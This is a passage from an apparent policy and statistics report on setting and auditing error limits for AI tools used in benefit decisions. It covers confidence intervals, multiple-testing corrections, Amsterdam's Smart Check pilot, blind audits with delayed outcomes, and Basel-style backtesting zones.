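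Segments that combine several characteristics quickly become too small to measure reliably. Five claim types, four languages and ten offices make 200 combinations, so an audit of 1,000 claims would average five claims in each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators tend to drop very small groups or merge them into a mixed "other" category. The US national school assessment, for example, doesn't publish an average for a group with fewer than 62 students. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) report in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* that in some years this rule left out American Indian and Alaska Native students in more than 40 states.

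Agencies have an easier remedy than schools do, because they can choose which claims to audit. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about 100 with translated documents. The agency could instead draw 500 from each segment, as long as it reweights the results to calculate the overall error rate. Without reweighting, the example's overall error rate would appear to be 8 percent, double the true rate. If a segment has only 40 claims a month, the agency can audit all of them.

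It should also choose its segments before it looks at the results. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for testing medical-imaging models, warn against choosing groups to test after seeing which ones look bad. With 200 combinations, a few will look bad by chance.

### What a small sample can show

If an audit finds 8 errors in 100 claims, the best estimate of the error rate is 8 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 15 percent. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. If the limit is 5 percent, this audit does not establish whether the tool meets it.

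The figures come from the Wilson interval, which contains every possible true rate that is reasonably compatible with the sample. *Compatible* here means that the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of the supposed rate. For an observed share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The usual textbook method, the Wald interval, takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 3 to 13 percent for the same audit. It fails if the audit finds no errors, because the interval then has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer Wilson's method in small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested how often several kinds of 95 percent interval contain the true value. The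 Wald interval did so less than 95 percent of the time throughout. Wilson's was usually within 2.5 points of 95 percent and dropped to 89 percent at worst, in samples of 11 with a true rate of 95 percent. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval almost always exceeded 95 percent. For 8 errors in 100, it would give 3.5 to 15.2 percent, close enough to Wilson's that an agency could use either.

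An audit that finds no errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is 5 percent, a random sample of 60 claims has a 4.6 percent chance (0.95^60) of containing no errors, so a clean sample of that size only just supports the conclusion that the rate is below 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of claims gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample, at about 95 percent confidence. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditors examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity.

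A small audit can show that a tool's error rate is far above the limit, but an agency needs a much larger sample when the rate is within a percentage point or two of it. If the true error rate is 13 percent, auditing about 30 claims will typically put the whole interval above the 5 percent limit. Showing that a tool with a 3 percent error rate is below the limit takes about 460 claims. Showing that a tool with a 6 percent error rate is above it takes about 1,800, which is nearly every translated claim the example agency receives in a month.

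When the interval around a segment's estimated error rate includes the limit, the agency has to decide who bears the burden of proof. It can let the tool keep its role until the whole interval is above the limit, or withhold the role until the whole interval is below it. The second rule suits decisions that are hard to undo. It also gives the agency a reason to pay for larger audits, whereas under the first rule a small audit makes the tool more likely to keep its role.

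### False alarms and pooled estimates

Testing many segments produces false alarms. Suppose the agency audits 100 claims in each of 20 segments and restricts the tool wherever it finds 10 or more errors. Even if the true error rate is 5 percent in every segment, each has a 2.8 percent chance of reaching 10 errors, and there is a 44 percent chance that at least one will. Repeating the audit every month makes a false alarm more likely.

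The standard correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Sutariya and Petersen use Holm's slightly more lenient version, which applies the strictest threshold to the most extreme result and relaxes it step by step for the others. In the example, Bonferroni's correction would raise the threshold from 10 errors to 13 and cut the overall risk of a false alarm from 44 to 3 percent. But it would also cut the chance of catching the translated segment, whose true error rate is 13 percent, from 85 to 54 percent.

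A second sample works better. The agency would keep the threshold at 10 errors, audit another 100 claims in any segment that reaches it, and act only if the second sample also reaches 10. The overall risk of a false alarm would then be under 2 percent, and the chance of catching the translated segment would be 73 percent. The extra audits are a small burden compared with the harm of leaving 260 wrongful recommendations a month in place.

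Another approach changes the estimates themselves. Under partial pooling, the agency moves each segment's estimate towards what the other segments would predict, and moves it furthest where the sample is small. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used this formula for the share of weight that a segment's own result receives:

weight on own result = A ÷ (A + s²)

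Here s² is the sampling variance of the segment's result, and A measures how much segments typically differ from their predicted rates. In tests on language models that answered questions on many topics, the method had on average 30 percent less squared error than separate estimates for each topic, and its intervals were 20 percent narrower.

That is a gain across all topics, but a regulator or claimant cares about the worst segment. Suppose the error rate predicted from the other segments is 3 percent, and segments typically differ from their predictions by 2 percentage points. An audit of translated claims finds 4 errors in 30, or 13 percent. The formula gives that result a weight of only 9 percent, so the pooled estimate is 4.0 percent and the tool passes. Even with 13 errors in 100, the pooled estimate is 5.6 percent, barely over the limit. Pooling assumes that the segments resemble each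 other, but the agency set up a separate segment for translated claims because it suspected that they differ from the rest.

Yavuz and Kaplan measured this risk in a simulation of US school tests, where they knew the true average of each group. With a standard pooling model, 95 percent intervals for small groups contained the true value only 72 percent of the time, and only 50 percent when the states differed more from each other. Their own model, which uses the data to estimate how much to pool for each characteristic separately, reached 93 percent in both conditions. But its estimates missed by about 11 points on a 500-point scale, compared with 5 to 7 for the standard model. For a small group, an interval that contains the true value as often as it should will be wide unless the method assumes something about the group.

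Full pooling, which gives every segment the same estimate, is worse for this purpose. *SureMap* (2024) found that full pooling did best only when data were extremely scarce and did poorly on small groups.

Pooling can still help an agency decide where to audit next. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), which concerns health data, selects a group only if a pooled model gives a high enough probability that the group's benefit exceeds a preset level. An agency could similarly audit more claims in any segment where the pooled model gives a substantial probability that the error rate is above the limit. The agency should not clear a segment on a pooled estimate alone, and it should publish the segment's own result and interval next to the pooled ones.

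### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The evidence comes mostly from simulations and benchmarks. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector AI in actual use are rare. Amsterdam's Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code and documents and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The main account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis for them, some figures didn't match the earlier ones, but the overall picture was the same.

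A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's tool, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworker's first selection, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found wrongdoing. Its typical error was therefore a needless investigation, which can delay a payment. Staff still made the final decision on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register.

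The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It did not use nationality, gender or age, but it could still reproduce the habits of past investigators because the city trained it on 3,400 of their investigations. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7 percent of applications.

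Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness. Its figures for the original model were:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share needed no investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
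| False positive rate | Of those who needed no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate. The figures imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. Because of this difference, the measures conflict. If the model had wrongly flagged 30 percent of the people who needed no investigation in each group, the false positive rates would have been equal, but the false positive shares would have been 16 percent of all Dutch applicants and 12 percent of all non-Dutch applicants.

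An imperfect model can't equalise every measure of bias when the underlying rates differ between groups, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable for a tool that selects people for intrusive checks. Like the limits in the constructed example, the false positive share uses everyone in the group as its denominator.

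The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were wrongly flagged 14 percent more often than women. Unusually, the city also measured bias among its caseworkers, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

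To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality among the applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating. It did the reverse among applicants who needed no investigation. This weakened the link the model could learn between a migration background and suspicion. On the old applications, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

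As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in the false discovery rate and put full-time parents at a greater disadvantage. The model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic would not guarantee fairness for people who combine several, such as women with a migration background.

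The live pilot took place in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than before and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have fixed. It found no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

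Chance may explain part of the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a 22 percent higher rate for women would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The real numbers may have been more conclusive, but the 22 percent figure is hard to interpret without a confidence interval.

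In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that the pilot would stop. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test for about 12 more months but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

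Amsterdam then went back to using caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found their selections biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision with consequences. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI should face a higher standard than people. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed Smart Check from the start. It considered the tool disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but it also regarded the existing system as discriminatory.

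Comparing the model with caseworkers working without it would settle part of this dispute, but the pilot did not measure that baseline properly. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old selection process, leaving nothing to compare it with. In live use, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers had been, so it may have been no less fair than the process it replaced. The decision to stop was still sound because the tool was supposed to reduce needless investigations and instead increased investigations, which was a failure regardless of how fairness is defined.

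A lack of certainty about bias is a weaker reason to stop. Rotterdam also abandoned an improved version of its model for re-examining welfare recipients because it could not rule out bias, according to the Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients*. No audit can rule out every difference between groups, only show that a gap is probably smaller than a stated size. A city therefore has to set a tolerable gap in advance and run the pilot long enough to measure it. With 1,600 applications, the tolerable gap would have had to be fairly wide.

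Setting a maximum error rate for each segment avoids some of the problems with requiring equal rates. A city can make two groups' rates equal by treating one group worse, but it can't meet a limit that way. An accurate enough tool can also meet limits on several error measures at once, even when it can't equalise all of them across groups. Limits don't replace anti-discrimination law, since a tool could meet a 5 percent limit for every group and still err five times as often for one group as for another.

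The tolerable error rate also depends on the tool's purpose. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, Amsterdam has used software since July 2025 to identify requests that qualify for local tax relief, with staff making the final decision. If staff still read the requests it misses, an error mostly means a longer wait for the applicant. That could justify a higher error limit than for a tool that picks out suspects.

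### Limits for the constructed example

The example agency divides claims by type of benefit and by whether they include translated documents. One-off payments are in the lower-risk tier and have the break-even limit of 5 percent. Monthly benefits are in the higher-risk tier because people live on them. Their limit is the cap of 4 percent, which is staff's rate of wrongful denials across the caseload. Translated claims have the same limit as other claims in their tier, even if staff do worse on them.

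The limits apply to the share of all claims in the segment that the tool wrongly recommends denying. They assume that the tool's wrongful awards stay at 1 percent. Each additional percentage point of wrongful awards would lower the break-even limit by 0.2 points. The limit for monthly benefits would also fall once the break-even figure dropped below 4 percent. The last column gives the smallest audit sample that, if it contained no errors, could show that the tool is below the limit.

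| Segment | Claims a month | Risk tier | Limit | Tool's rate | Result | Smallest error-free sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off payments, standard | 6,000 | Lower | 5% | 4% | Within limit | 59 |
| Monthly benefits, standard | 12,000 | Higher | 4% | 2.5% | Within limit | 74 |
| One-off payments, translated documents | 500 | Lower | 5% | 10% | Over limit | 59 |
| Monthly benefits, translated documents | 1,500 | Higher | 4% | 14% | Over limit | 74 |

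## How can errors be counted when outcomes come late?

The limits in the table are useful only if the agency can tell which of the tool's recommendations were wrong, and usually nobody reports the errors. If the agency wrongly refuses a claimant, the claimant may give up, and the closed file then looks like that of someone who wasn't entitled to the benefit. To get an error rate, the agency has to work out the correct answers itself for a sample of cases.

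### Why the true answer is missing

In some fields the correct answer does become known, but late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. At VA's pace of updates, an outcome that arrived after six months would reflect the performance of a version at least three updates old.

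In other fields, the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that courts can observe reoffending only among the defendants they release, and that child-welfare agencies see some outcomes only for the referrals they investigate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases without them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this requires every kind of case to have some chance of follow-up. If staff always screen out a certain kind of referral, there are no known outcomes of that kind to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a judge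 may act on information missing from the data, so two defendants who look identical on file may differ in ways that matter.

A benefits agency may re-examine the cases of people it pays, for example at an annual review, but it has little reason to reopen a refused claim. If it counts only the errors that come up later, it will find wrongful awards but miss most wrongful denials, which the example agency considers five times as bad.

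Acting on a tool's prediction can also change the outcome. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) discusses a tool that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would come back without extra care, and nurses' follow-up calls prevent half of those returns. The hospital then records 20 returns, so the share of flags that look correct falls from 40 to 20 percent, although the predictions are as good as before. The share would fall further if the calls prevented more returns.

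The tool's advice can change the decision that the agency later treats as the right answer, even though it can't change whether the claimant was eligible. If the agency scores the tool against final decisions, and reviewers correct half of its wrongful denials, the error rate on translated claims appears to be 6.5 percent instead of 13. If reviewers accepted every recommendation, the error rate would appear to be zero.

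### What appeals leave out

The agency already has data on appeal reversals, but these miss some errors. The best figures on what they miss come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans and often require approval before treatment. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts, and in some cases physicians, re-examined a random sample of 250 refusals from one week of 2019 and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2018, plans refused 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, or just under 6 percent. The two figures cover different years and slightly different sets of insurers, but the gap is probably too wide for those differences to explain.

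More recent figures show how little appeals alone can establish about the share of refusals that were wrong. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of refusals that year. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals, or about 9 percent of all refusals. Even if every appeal produced the right answer, the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent, because nobody checked the 88.5 percent that went unappealed.

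Reversals are also imperfect evidence of error in the cases that people do appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that a high reversal rate may mean that the original requests lacked documents, in which case the refusals may have been correct given what was on file. Reversals can also increase without insurers making more mistakes if people appeal a larger share of refusals. That share rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024.

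The worst problem for a segment limit is that some groups appeal less than others. In the constructed example, with half of the errors corrected, 270 people with standard claims and 130 with translated ones wrongly lose a benefit each month. Suppose 20 percent of the first group appeal and win, but only 5 percent of the second, who have to argue their case in a foreign language. The agency would see about 54 reversals among 18,000 standard claims and 6 or 7 among 2,000 translated ones. The tool would appear to treat both segments equally, with roughly 3 reversals per 1,000 claims in each. Reversal counts also leave out wrongful awards, because nobody appeals them.

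### The blind random audit

An audit sample avoids these problems because the agency picks the cases at random. It hides the tool's recommendation and the staff decision from the auditor, who decides the claim from the original file and asks for missing evidence if necessary. The agency then compares the three answers to calculate the tool's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers caught.

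For translated claims, the auditor needs the original documents and a fresh translation. An auditor who reads the same faulty translation the tool used will probably make the same mistake and record the tool's wrong recommendation as correct.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly granted 2 percent of claims that the tool was right to recommend denying, the tool's 3 percent error rate would appear to be 5 percent. A second auditor should decide every claim on which the first auditor and the tool disagree, again without seeing either answer. This removes most false errors, but it can't reveal errors that the tool and the first auditor share.

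The American unemployment insurance system has used audits based on this principle for decades to check decisions made by staff rather than AI. The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes the procedure. Every week, each state draws random samples of paid claims and of three types of denial, with at least 150 denials of each type a year. Investigators contact claimants, employers and others with relevant information. They know what the state decided, so the audit isn't blind. In the year to June 2023, they found that between 11 and 13 percent of denials were improper, depending on the type. This implies about 740,000 improper denials out of 6.1 million, an estimate based on fewer than 23,000 audited cases.

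Samples of this size give national figures that are precise to within a percentage point, but figures for a single state are less precise. In California, 128 audited denials of one type gave an improper rate of 36 percent, plus or minus 9 points.

How thoroughly auditors investigate affects what they find. In a 1991 pilot, telephone investigations cost about half as much as in-person ones, but in three of the four states they found only 60 percent as much overpaid money. An agency also can't safely leave out the people it fails to reach, because among audited paid claims, 14 percent had errors when the claimant answered the questionnaire and 25 percent when the claimant didn't. For denials, investigators did not interview the claimant in 43 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the type of denial, and had to rely on employers and records.

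Audits take time too. The U.S. Department of Labor generally posts this programme's payment-accuracy figures 120 days after the quarter ends, so an error made at the start of a quarter can take about seven months to appear in them. That delay is acceptable for an annual account but much too long for deciding whether to keep a tool in its role. An agency making that decision needs to finish auditing each case within a few weeks, even if it later corrects a few of the results.

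An audit works best where the right answer depends on facts that already exist. An auditor can determine whether a claimant met the rules on the day of the claim, but not whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A bank can find that out by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, if it accepts some losses. A child-welfare agency could investigate a random share of the referrals it screens out, but this would intrude on families it had no other reason to visit.

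### Shadow running and cases with known answers

Shadow running keeps the tool's recommendation from influencing the decision or the outcome. It also lets the agency compare the recommendation with the staff decision as soon as the staff member decides.

However, the comparison measures disagreement, and the tool isn't always the one that is wrong. At the error rates assumed for standard claims (4 percent wrongful denials and 6 percent wrongful awards for staff, 3 and 1 percent for the tool), staff and the tool will disagree on about 13 percent of claims if their errors are unrelated, and the tool will be right in nearly three-quarters of those. An agency that treated every disagreement as a tool error would restrict a tool that makes fewer errors than its staff. The agency still needs auditors to settle the disagreements and to check some claims on which staff and the tool agree, in case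 both are wrong.

Shadow running is also the obvious way to measure the unaided baseline, but the result depends on who does the unaided work. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) distinguish the effects of first seeing a tool, getting used to it, and having to work without it after getting used to it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with changes of this kind. Hiding the recommendation on a random tenth of claims may therefore give a misleading baseline, because the staff who decide those claims use the tool on the rest. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the tool at randomly assigned times for different people, and including some people who always have it and some who never do. A large agency could do this office by office.

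Inserting cases with known answers into the queue is faster still. The agency takes old claims whose correct decisions are settled, removes identifying details, and sends them through the tool along with live work, with a safeguard against real payments. The same cases can also test reviewers. Since the cases stay the same, any change in the score after an update must come from the new version or its settings. An agency could insert 200 old translated claims on the day of an update and have the results that evening.

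A test on settled cases can't detect a change in the claims people now send in. The answers go out of date when the law changes, and a developer with access to the cases can tune the tool to them, deliberately or not. Settled cases may also be unusually clear. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence about the live error rate, but a sudden fall in the score is a good reason to stop an update.

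### Indirect signals

Agencies often rely on measures that can be calculated without knowing the correct decisions, most commonly the override rate. This rate depends on how many errors the tool makes, how many of them staff notice, and how often staff override a correct recommendation. In the constructed example, a 50 percent catch rate produces 130 justified overrides a month on translated claims. If tired reviewers caught only a quarter of the errors, that number would fall to 65. The tool would appear to have halved its errors, but 65 more people a month would be losing a benefit. A sudden change in the override rate deserves investigation, but the rate can't establish whether the tool meets its limit.

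Another common method compares incoming data with data from an earlier period. It would detect that the agency had begun to receive more handwritten documents, or documents in a new language. It can't detect a change in the correct answer for claims that look the same as before, as happens when a court reinterprets an eligibility rule. Solozobov tested a combination of such signals on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes. The signals detected every change that affected the incoming data, but missed the change that affected only the link between the data and fraud. Incoming data can also shift without making the tool less accurate, and staff who receive many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously.

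A simulation by Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, gives figures for both the delay and the failure of input monitoring to detect errors. They trained a model on a survey of mental health among technology workers to predict who had sought treatment, and used the same survey to build a generator of artificial respondents. Then, in 20 steps, they halved the strength of the link between "my condition interferes with my work" and seeking treatment, as if employees had come to believe that professional help was useless. The distribution of answers to the other questions did not change. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right, known as its precision, fell from 78 percent to 69 percent.

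A simple detector received the true outcomes after different delays. It raised an alarm when precision was more than 5 points below its starting value. Each step represented about 1.7 days.

| Delay before outcomes arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, after about 10 days |
| One week | Step 10, after about 17 days |
| One month | None within the 20 steps |
| One year | None within the 20 steps |

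The last two rows need careful interpretation because the simulation covered only about 34 days. The delay postpones the alarm, which would have come at about step 24, or day 40, with a month's delay and after roughly 375 days with a year's delay. The first alarm was also partly luck, since a drop of 5 points isn't far outside the random variation in samples of 500. Precision recovered at the next step, and the detector with immediate outcomes did not fire again until step 10, after which it fired every time.

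None of three kinds of input monitor gave a useful warning. One never raised an alert. Another did not flag the feature whose meaning had changed. The third raised alerts at 14 of the 21 measurements, including some before precision had fallen, because it tested 22 features at a time and one of them usually looked abnormal by chance. Lafrance and colleagues designed the change to leave the inputs unaffected, so the result shows that such monitors can miss a serious decline, but not how often they do. Even so, it means that a lack of alerts from an input monitor can't be taken as evidence that a tool is within its limit.

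Some methods estimate the error rate from the tool's own confidence. If the tool makes 100 recommendations, each with 90 percent confidence, the method counts 10 errors. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses this idea to fill in outcomes that are still pending. In its tests, this improved estimates of the share of actual positive cases that the model found in some real datasets, but only partly corrected other measures. The estimate depends on how accurate the tool's confidence is, and a tool that has started to misread a new kind of document may still report the same confidence as before.

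Early outcomes can stand in for late ones, for example readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes can become less reliable over time, so an agency has to keep checking them against the late outcomes. They also cite a review that found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release, so for most of these tools, apparently no one has yet chosen which signals to track.

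### How a restriction changes the evidence

When the agency restricts a tool, it also changes the data it will later use to judge whether the tool has improved.

Recommendation-only mode gives the agency a large and convenient set of human decisions, but staff made them after seeing the tool's recommendation. The decisions show how often staff go along with the tool, so the agency can't treat them as correct answers or as clean data for retraining the tool.

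Expanded human review produces many more checked cases, but it can't replace an audit because reviewers miss some errors. Suppose a tool wrongly denies 260 of 2,000 translated claims, a rate of 13 percent. If staff review all the claims and catch half of the wrongful denials, they report a rate of 6.5 percent. If they catch a third, they report 4.3 percent, and the tool appears to meet a 5 percent limit. Closer checks can also make the tool seem to get worse just after the restriction begins, because reviewers find more errors when they look harder. A small blind sample alongside the review solves both problems.

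After a rollback, the recent audit results are irrelevant because they describe the version that was just withdrawn. Old results for the reinstated version help only if claims haven't changed much since then.

An agency that withdraws a tool can keep measuring its errors only by running it in shadow mode, where caseworkers don't see its recommendations, and continuing to audit those recommendations. The agency should do this by default, unless the reason for withdrawal also forbids processing the data.

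### The monthly workload in the constructed example

The agency can review far fewer claims if it samples them by the tool's recommendation. Wrongful denials can occur only among recommended denials, and the agency knows how many of those there are. Suppose 28 percent of claims in each segment should be refused. Given its known error rates, the tool then recommends denial in 30 percent of standard claims and 40 percent of translated ones. Among standard claims, its 3 percent error rate corresponds to 10 percent of recommended denials, and the 5 percent limit corresponds to 16.7 percent. The agency then needs to review about 120 recommended denials to show that the tool is below the limit, compared with about 460 claims drawn from the whole segment.

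Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also samples more heavily, within each group, the cases that seem most likely to be wrong. Weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as every case has some chance of being selected. A bad guess about which cases are risky makes the estimate less precise.

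The example agency audits 150 recommended denials in each segment. It adds 100 recommended grants, partly to check the assumed 1 percent rate of wrongful awards and partly so that auditors can't guess the recommendation from a file's presence in the sample. A rough check on awards is enough, since a small rise in wrongful awards barely changes the limit. We assume that a standard claim takes an hour to decide from scratch and a translated one takes an hour and a half. We also assume that first auditors err in about 5 percent of cases.

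| | Standard | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a month | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Recommended denials | 5,400 | 800 |
| Claims audited | 250 | 250 |
| Second readings after a disagreement | about 30 | about 60 |
| Hours of work | 280 | 465 |
| Wrongful denials the audit should find | 15 | 49 |
| 95 percent interval, as a share of all claims in the segment | 1.8% to 4.8% | 10.3% to 16.2% |

The audit takes a total of 745 hours a month, or nearly six full-time auditors at 130 working hours each. Deciding all 20,000 claims by hand at the same pace would take 21,000 hours, so the audit takes about 3.5 percent of that time. The translated segment accounts for more than 60 percent of the audit hours but only a tenth of the claims.

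For translated claims, the result is clear within a month. For standard claims, random variation would leave the upper end of the interval above 5 percent in about one month out of three, even though the tool is within the limit. Combining three months of audits would almost always bring the upper end below 5 percent, provided the agency hasn't changed the tool's version during that time.

The table uses a 5 percent limit for both segments. If the agency also separates one-off payments from monthly benefits, its audit workload rises, mainly because of standard one-off payments. The tool's error rate for those payments is 4 percent, so close to the limit that the agency would have to audit about 480 recommended denials to tell the two rates apart, more than it audits in both segments together.

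## When should a restriction start, and when should it end?

An audit gives the agency a count of errors, and a trigger determines when that count leads to a restriction. If the trigger is too sensitive, the agency will restrict sound tools whose error counts were high by chance, and if it is too lax, failing tools will remain unrestricted. Bank supervisors have dealt with this problem since the 1990s, when they began raising capital requirements for banks whose risk models were wrong too often.

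### The Basel zones

When a bank uses its own model to measure market risk, the model forecasts a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, supervisors count the days when the actual loss was larger than the forecast, which are called exceptions. An accurate model should produce two or three. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, sorts the results into three zones and sets a capital multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions.

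The last two columns of the table give the error probabilities if supervisors rejected every model that reached that number and accepted all others. The "97% model" produces forecasts that cover the loss on only 97 percent of days.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Accurate model rejected | 97% model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | – | – |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
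| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 4.1% | 23.7% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 77.9% |

The Committee rejected a single cut-off because none keeps both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances low. A cut-off at five would reject one accurate (99%) model in nine and still accept one 97% model in eight. It would also accept a 98% model 43.9 percent of the time. Raising the cut-off to seven would accept nearly all accurate models, but also more than a third of the 97% models. The difference between 97 and 99 percent matters because, if trading results follow a normal distribution, an accurate model's risk figure is nearly 25 percent higher than a 97% model's.

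A result in the amber zone could come from a sound model or a faulty one. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the zones, the bank's capital requirement then goes up unless the bank can show that it shouldn't. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is faulty. They raise the capital multiplier automatically and may forbid the bank to use the model. The Committee allows for rare cases in which a single sudden change in the markets causes many exceptions.

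The amber increase penalises the bank, but it also gives it more protection while it and the supervisor look for the cause of the exceptions. Five exceptions in 250 suggest that the model covers only 98 percent of days, and the Committee chose the increases so that the extra capital would roughly make up the shortfall. Extra checking by staff can similarly protect claimants while the cause of an AI tool's errors is investigated.

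The current rules also apply to each segment separately. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level has to stop using its model and calculate its capital by a standard formula, while the bank's other desks can keep using their models.

### Zones for 250 audited claims

The Basel Committee also explains how to set the zones for other sample sizes. Amber begins at the smallest number for which an accurate model has at least a 95 percent chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer. Red begins where that chance reaches 99.99 percent. The same calculation works for a tolerated error rate of 5 percent. If an agency draws 250 claims at random from a segment and the tool errs in exactly 5 percent of them on average, the probability of finding k errors or fewer is:

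P(X ≤ k) = sum from i = 0 to k of C(250, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(250 − i)

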